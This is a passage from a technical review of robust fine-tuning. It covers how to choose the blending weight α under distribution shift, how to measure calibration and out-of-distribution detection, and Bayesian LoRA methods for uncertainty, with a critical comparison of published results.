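Wortsman and colleagues recommend α = 0.5 when nothing is known about the new domain. In the ViT-B/16 results above, this value scores 0.5 points lower under shift than the best single value. Choosing α for the highest ImageNet accuracy is riskier, because values from 0.65 to 0.75 tie at 82.6% on ImageNet while average accuracy under shift falls from 61.4% to 59.8% over that range.

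A more cautious rule is to take the smallest α at which ID validation accuracy at least matches the unblended fine-tuned model's. On the published results, this rule would select 0.50 for ViT-B/16 and 0.40 for the larger CLIP, and both choices score within half a point of the best average accuracy under shift. The rule works less well when only the classifier is trained. For ViT-B/16, it would select 0.85 and score 58.8% under shift, compared with 61.0% at α = 0.5. Nobody seems to have tested this rule on new data, so 0.5 is the safer default.

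Even α = 0.5 may not suit every model. For an image model pre-trained on labelled photographs, Wortsman and colleagues highlight α = 0.8, which kept ImageNet accuracy within 0.2 points of the fine-tuned model's and gained 2.2 points under distribution shift.

Tuning α on the OOD test sets inflates results. The best value for ViT-B/16 was about 0.7 on ImageNet-V2 but between 0.2 and 0.3 on the paintings and cartoons of ImageNet-R. Choosing the best α separately for each shifted set would raise the average from 63.0% to 63.9%. The problem is mainly that this tuning uses knowledge of the new domain that a practitioner wouldn't have. Overfitting to chance is less of a concern because only one number is tuned on thousands of images.

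A gain of 0.9 points is small compared with the 9 points from blending, but it is large enough to change the ranking of competing methods. The gain was much larger on the video frames in YTBB-Robust, where the best α gave 96.0%, compared with 89.7% at 0.5. The default of 0.5 isn't entirely independent of the test sets either, because Wortsman and colleagues recommended it after seeing that it worked well on them.

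R-Adapter's ImageNet results all use α = 0.5, so its lead there doesn't come from tuning α. Kim and colleagues used 0.8 for matching pictures with captions and 0.4 for labelling regions of images, which they call optimal. If they found those values on the test data, the results are somewhat inflated. After training on MS-COCO, R-Adapter ranked the correct picture first for 78.4% of Flickr30K captions, compared with 77.3% for blended FLYP, a difference small enough for the choice of α to matter.

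When some labelled images from the new domain are available, one can tune α on part of them and test on the rest, without retraining. Images from a different domain are less useful. For ViT-B/16, the values of α that tie for best on ImageNet-R would give an average of 58.1% to 59.1% on the other four shifted sets, while α = 0.5 gives 59.1% without tuning.

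## Do adapted models know when an input is unfamiliar?

Even the blended CLIP model from the previous section misclassified more than a third of the shifted images. Such mistakes do less harm if the model's confidence falls when it is likely to be wrong, because someone can then check the answer or pass the image to a stronger model. A slightly less accurate model whose confidence falls in this way may therefore be safer to use than one that stays confident when it is wrong.

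### Measuring confidence

Expected calibration error (ECE) compares confidence with accuracy. One sorts a model's N answers into groups by confidence, usually 15, and computes

ECE = Σ (n_k / N) · |accuracy_k − confidence_k|

where n_k is the number of answers in group k. Suppose a model answers ten questions. It is 90% confident on six of them and gets three right, and it is 50% confident on the other four and gets two right. The first group has a gap of 40 points and the second has none, so the ECE is 0.6 × 40 + 0.4 × 0 = 24 points.

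If the same model had been 50% confident on all ten questions, its ECE would be zero, because it got five right. But its confidence would be useless for finding the wrong answers. A low ECE therefore doesn't show that a model's confidence is higher on its right answers than on its wrong ones.

Negative log-likelihood (NLL) is the average of −log p, where p is the probability that the model assigned to the correct answer. Confident mistakes raise it sharply. A question scores 0.36 if the model gave the correct answer a probability of 70%, and 4.61 if the probability was 1%. A model that gives each of four options 25% always scores 1.39, which is a useful baseline.

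AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) measures how well a score separates familiar from unfamiliar inputs. It equals the probability that a random familiar input scores higher than a random unfamiliar one, so guessing gives 50%. If two familiar inputs score 0.9 and 0.7, and two unfamiliar ones score 0.8 and 0.4, the familiar input scores higher in three of the four pairs, so the AUROC is 75%. The score can be the model's confidence or another measure, such as the entropy that Zheng and colleagues used to switch adapters on and off.

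### Detecting requests that fit no label

Cho, Park and colleagues (2023) ran an early systematic test in *Probing Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Language Models with Parameter-Efficient Transfer Learning*. They adapted six language models, from the smallest GPT-2 to the 6-billion-parameter GPT-J, to sort users' requests by intent. Their abstract mentions three tasks, but the results cover two datasets. CLINC150 has 150 intents and a separate set of requests very different from all of them. Banking77 has 77 banking intents, some of which they held out as unfamiliar, so the unfamiliar requests closely resemble the familiar ones.

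The detector that worked best was the energy score,

T · log Σ exp(fᵢ / T)

where fᵢ is the model's raw score for label i and T is a constant. It is high when at least one label fits the request well. The table gives AUROC in percent. Ranges cover three versions of each PEFT method, which trained 0.1%, 0.5% and 1% as many parameters as the model has:

| Method | CLINC150: smallest GPT-2 | CLINC150: GPT-J | Banking77: smallest GPT-2 | Banking77: GPT-J |
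|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probing | 83.0 | 91.9 | 73.0 | 89.1 |
| Full fine-tuning | 96.8 | 98.4 | 90.1 | 93.7 |
| LoRA | 95.0–96.4 | 97.8–98.5 | 91.2–91.4 | 94.7–95.8 |
| Bottleneck adapter | 95.6–96.6 | 96.8–98.5 | 91.3–92.9 | 95.4–95.8 |
| Prefix tuning | 95.5–97.0 | 97.9–98.6 | 91.2–92.1 | 94.0–94.9 |

Larger models generally detected unfamiliar requests better. Cho and colleagues also conclude that PEFT beats full fine-tuning once the model is large enough, but their results only partly support this. On CLINC150, only four of the nine PEFT versions of GPT-J beat full fine-tuning, by at most 0.2 points. On Banking77, all nine beat it, but so did all nine PEFT versions of the smallest GPT-2. PEFT's advantage seems to depend more on how similar the unfamiliar requests are to the familiar ones than on model size.

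The one clear failure was prefix tuning with GPT-Neo on Banking77, which scored between 80.8% and 89.7%, compared with 92.5% for full fine-tuning. Linear probing was also much worse than full fine-tuning throughout, so preserving the pre-trained features is evidently not enough for good detection.

The choice of detector can matter more than the fine-tuning method. For the smallest GPT-2 with LoRA, the energy score reached 95.8% on CLINC150, but a score based on the distance between a request's features and those of the training data reached only 77.6%. With GPT-J, the two detectors differed by less than a point.

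### Newer detectors

A survey, *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), reports more recent evidence that large language models detect unfamiliar text well even without fine-tuning, and that fine-tuning on familiar data can improve detection. One of the methods it describes compares the adapted model with the original:

score(x) = log p_adapted(x) − log p_original(x)

Training on medical questions should raise the probability of medical text more than the probability of legal text, so a low score suggests an unfamiliar input. Subtracting the original model's value keeps a medical question from looking unfamiliar just because it contains rare words. This method suits PEFT because the original weights are still available.

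Other detectors use the adapter itself. *LoRA-BAM* (2025) uses the LoRA layers of a model trained on medical questions from MedQA. It encloses the region of familiar questions in a set of boxes and rejects questions that fall outside all of them. It reportedly rejected more questions from other domains than an earlier detector based on LoRA weights, while still accepting most reworded medical questions.

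Under domain shift, rejecting every unfamiliar input would discard some correct answers. *TrustLoRA* (2025) instead trains a rank-4 LoRA module to help detect failures, which include wrong answers on shifted inputs as well as inputs that fit no label.

### Averaging over many adapters

Ordinary LoRA training ends with a single adapter, although many others would fit the training data about as well. Those adapters mostly agree on familiar questions, because the training data constrain them there, but they may disagree on unfamiliar ones. Bayesian LoRA methods keep a probability distribution over adapters, draw N of them and average their predictions:

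p(y | x) ≈ (1/N) Σ p(y | x, W₀, Δᵢ)

Δᵢ is the i-th adapter, and N, the number of adapters, is typically between 4 and 10. If three adapters assign probabilities of 95%, 90% and 25% to the same answer, the average is 70%, so their disagreement lowers the model's confidence.

Having few trainable parameters makes it much easier to represent a distribution over them. The simplest flexible distribution is a Gaussian, which needs a variance for every parameter and a covariance for every pair. That is about 2.5 × 10¹⁹ numbers for all the weights of a 7-billion-parameter model, and about 10¹³ for a LoRA adapter with 4.48 million parameters. The adapter's numbers would still take 40 TB to store, so practical methods simplify further. *Bayesian Adaptation Gym* (Samplawski, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) explains that one method, BLoB, learns a separate variance for each entry of LoRA's matrix A and ignores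 covariances. Another, ScalaBL, uses only as many random numbers per adapter block as the block's rank.

### Fitting the distribution after or during training

*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) fits the distribution after ordinary training, with a Laplace approximation. It centres a Gaussian on the finished adapter θ\* and sets its spread from the curvature H of the training objective:

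q(θ) = N(θ\*, H⁻¹)

Laplace-LoRA estimates the uncertainty in a model's LoRA parameters from the curvature of the training objective around the trained solution. If the objective rises steeply when a parameter changes, the data determine that parameter well and its distribution is narrow. For a single parameter, a curvature of 100 gives a standard deviation of 0.1, and a curvature of 4 gives 0.5. The method needs no change to the training procedure, but it describes only the region around one solution, and that solution may already be overconfident.

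End-to-end methods learn the distribution during training by maximising

E_q[log p(data | θ)] − KL(q ‖ prior)

The first term rewards adapters that fit the data. The second measures how far the distribution q has moved from the prior, a broad starting distribution, and keeps q from collapsing onto a single adapter. BLoB, ScalaBL and two of the methods published in 2026 work this way.

*Bayesian-LoRA* (Lin, Guan and colleagues, 2026) draws small random matrices and expands them into LoRA's A and B matrices. This adds 0.42 million parameters to LoRA's 4.48 million. Compared with plain LoRA, training takes 1.2 times as long, and answering with four sampled adapters takes 2.8 times as long. Merging the average adapter into the weights avoids the delay in answering, but the resulting single model no longer averages over samples.

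Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *BaRA*, make the strength of each of the adapter's directions random:

y = W₀x + B(Φ ⊙ θ(x))

Φ holds strengths shared by all inputs, θ(x) holds strengths that depend on the input, and ⊙ multiplies them entry by entry, so BaRA is also a kind of per-input gate. However, a learned function sets the spread of θ(x), and nothing in the training objective makes that spread grow on inputs unlike the training data.

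In *Geometry-Aware Bayesian Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning on the Stiefel Manifold*, Tran, Le and colleagues (2026) present StePS, a method that trains several adapters together (four in the main experiments). Each update moves an adapter towards lower loss and away from the others, so that they don't all become the same. StePS also keeps the columns of each thin matrix at right angles, so that each column adds a distinct direction. The set of such matrices is called the Stiefel manifold. On one small dataset, StePS took 10.5 hours, compared with 1.4 for plain LoRA.

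### Results under small and large shifts

All three teams trained models on OpenBookQA, about 5,000 multiple-choice questions on school science. For a small shift they used ARC, another collection of school science questions, and for a large shift they used subjects from MMLU. Lin's team chose computer science, engineering, law and health, and the other two teams chose chemistry and physics. These are averages over each paper's results, with equal weight for each test:

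| Study and model | Method | ARC accuracy | ARC ECE | MMLU accuracy | MMLU ECE | MMLU NLL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Plain LoRA | 72.8% | 19.0 | 42.2% | 35.5 | 2.08 |
| | Temperature scaling | 72.4% | 7.9 | 43.3% | 18.2 | 1.41 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 73.9% | 4.3 | 42.7% | 17.2 | 1.39 |
| | BLoB | 72.0% | 7.5 | 42.9% | 19.2 | 1.79 |
| | Bayesian-LoRA | 74.2% | 6.7 | 43.1% | 15.2 | 1.28 |
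| Duan and colleagues, Qwen2.5-7B | Plain LoRA | 93.3% | 5.6 | 53.0% | 23.3 | 1.36 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 93.1% | 3.4 | 49.7% | 13.1 | 1.07 |
| | BLoB | 94.3% | 3.4 | 54.2% | 16.6 | 1.16 |
| | BaRA | 94.0% | 2.6 | 55.0% | 13.6 | 1.06 |
| Tran and colleagues, Llama-2-7B | Plain LoRA | 72.8% | 20.8 | 28.3% | 34.5 | 1.88 |
| | Laplace-LoRA | 73.2% | 19.4 | 32.5% | 29.5 | 1.74 |
| | BLoB | 72.4% | 10.0 | 35.2% | 16.0 | 1.47 |
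| | StePS | 74.1% | 15.2 | 36.7% | 26.2 | 1.68 |

Plain LoRA was overconfident in every case, and much more so on MMLU than on ARC. All the alternatives lowered the expected calibration error (ECE). Temperature scaling, which isn't Bayesian, divides a trained model's raw scores by one number, T, chosen on validation data. With four options scoring 4, 1, 1 and 1, setting T to 2 lowers confidence in the first option from 87% to 60% without changing the answer.

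On MMLU, a model that gives every option 25% gets an NLL of 1.39. None of the four Llama-2 methods in the StePS comparison did better than that, and in the Bayesian-LoRA comparison only Bayesian-LoRA was clearly better. So Llama-2's probabilities were of little or no value after a large shift, even where calibration had improved a lot. Qwen2.5 did better, especially with the Bayesian methods.

### Where the papers disagree

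The results for Laplace-LoRA conflict, even with the same base model. Lin and colleagues report that it cut the ECE on ARC from 19.0 to 4.3, while Tran and colleagues found almost no improvement. This may be because the original Laplace-LoRA work made predictions with a linear approximation of the model, while Tran's team evaluated every Bayesian method with four samples. Duan and colleagues also got erratic results from the method. When they trained and tested on the harder part of ARC, it raised the ECE from 10.1 to 37.9.

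BLoB's results conflict too. On OpenBookQA itself, it was about 4 points more accurate than plain LoRA in the Bayesian-LoRA paper but about 2 points less accurate in the StePS paper. Each team tested its own method against competitors it had less reason to tune, so these comparisons don't establish which method is best.

Lin and colleagues argue that end-to-end training works better under large shifts than corrections applied after training. Their table gives mixed support, because BLoB, which also trains end to end, had a higher ECE on MMLU than both Laplace-LoRA and temperature scaling.

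The plain LoRA baseline in the Bayesian-LoRA paper may also have been weak. The paper reports choosing every method's checkpoint by its negative log-likelihood (NLL) on validation data, yet plain LoRA scored 2.75 on a version of WinoGrande, which has two options per question. Giving each option 50% would score 0.69, and an early checkpoint should have come close to that. The paper also used label smoothing, which trains a model to avoid full confidence. If the baselines were trained without it, label smoothing could explain some of Bayesian-LoRA's advantage.

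Small differences in accuracy mean little in these tests. Temperature scaling can't change a model's answers, but the Bayesian-LoRA paper reports 44.4% accuracy on engineering with it and 41.2% for plain LoRA. The two figures must come from different models or runs, so a 3-point gap can appear even when a method has no effect on accuracy. Duan and colleagues claim that BaRA gains 3% to 7% over other Bayesian methods on MMLU, but it led BLoB by only 1.0 point in chemistry and 0.5 in physics, which is about one question or less in subjects with about 100 questions each.

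The base models are also old. Llama-2-7B dates from July 2023 and Qwen2.5-7B from September 2024. Lin's team tested a newer 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, but only on mathematics, without a shift.

Samplawski and colleagues, who also developed ScalaBL, argue that the usual tests don't suit newer models well. Fine-tuning a Qwen3 model on the harder part of ARC raised its accuracy only from 91.2% to 91.8%, which left little adaptation for a Bayesian method to improve. Temperature scaling was often competitive on familiar data, and the differences between methods shrank as the training set grew. Fine-tuning didn't always damage the probabilities in their tests. On a task of matching graphs to equations, it raised accuracy from 67.3% to 96.6% and lowered NLL from 1.92 to 0.09.

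### Better answers or more cautious mistakes?

A lower ECE can come from higher accuracy or from lower confidence. If a model is overconfident at every level of confidence, its average confidence is its accuracy plus its ECE. That is probably close to the truth here, so one can estimate how much each changed on MMLU:

| Method | Accuracy: plain LoRA | Accuracy: new method | Estimated confidence: plain LoRA | Estimated confidence: new method |
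|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bayesian-LoRA | 42.2% | 43.1% | 78% | 58% |
| BaRA | 53.0% | 55.0% | 76% | 69% |
| StePS | 28.3% | 36.7% | 63% | 63% |

Almost all of Bayesian-LoRA's improvement came from lower confidence. Its accuracy rose by less than a point on average, with a gain of 4.3 points in computer science and a loss of 3.7 in engineering. BaRA's improvement also came mostly from lower confidence.

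StePS is the exception: its confidence hardly changed, and its accuracy rose by 8 points. But plain LoRA scored close to the 25% expected from guessing, and much of the gain did not come from Bayesian averaging. A single adapter with the same orthogonality constraint reached 33.2%, so the rest of the method added 3.5 points. These results are weak evidence of better answers because they come from two tests of about 100 questions each.

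Lower confidence in mistakes is still useful, but only if confidence falls more on wrong answers than on right ones. The StePS paper includes an extreme example of a misleadingly low ECE. On the small version of WinoGrande, BLoB had an ECE of 2.7, compared with 27.9 for plain LoRA, because it was unsure of almost every answer. Its accuracy was only 52.8%, barely above chance, while plain LoRA's was 70.9%.

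A more direct test would use AUROC to measure how well the model separates its right answers from its wrong ones on shifted questions, instead of familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones. ECE doesn't measure this ability, and NLL mixes it with accuracy and calibration. Until such results are available, temperature scaling is a sensible first choice for a team that mainly wants less overconfidence. In Lin's comparison, it lowered ECE on MMLU from 35.5 to 18.2, most of the way to Bayesian-LoRA's 15.2. It requires fitting only one number and running the model once per question.
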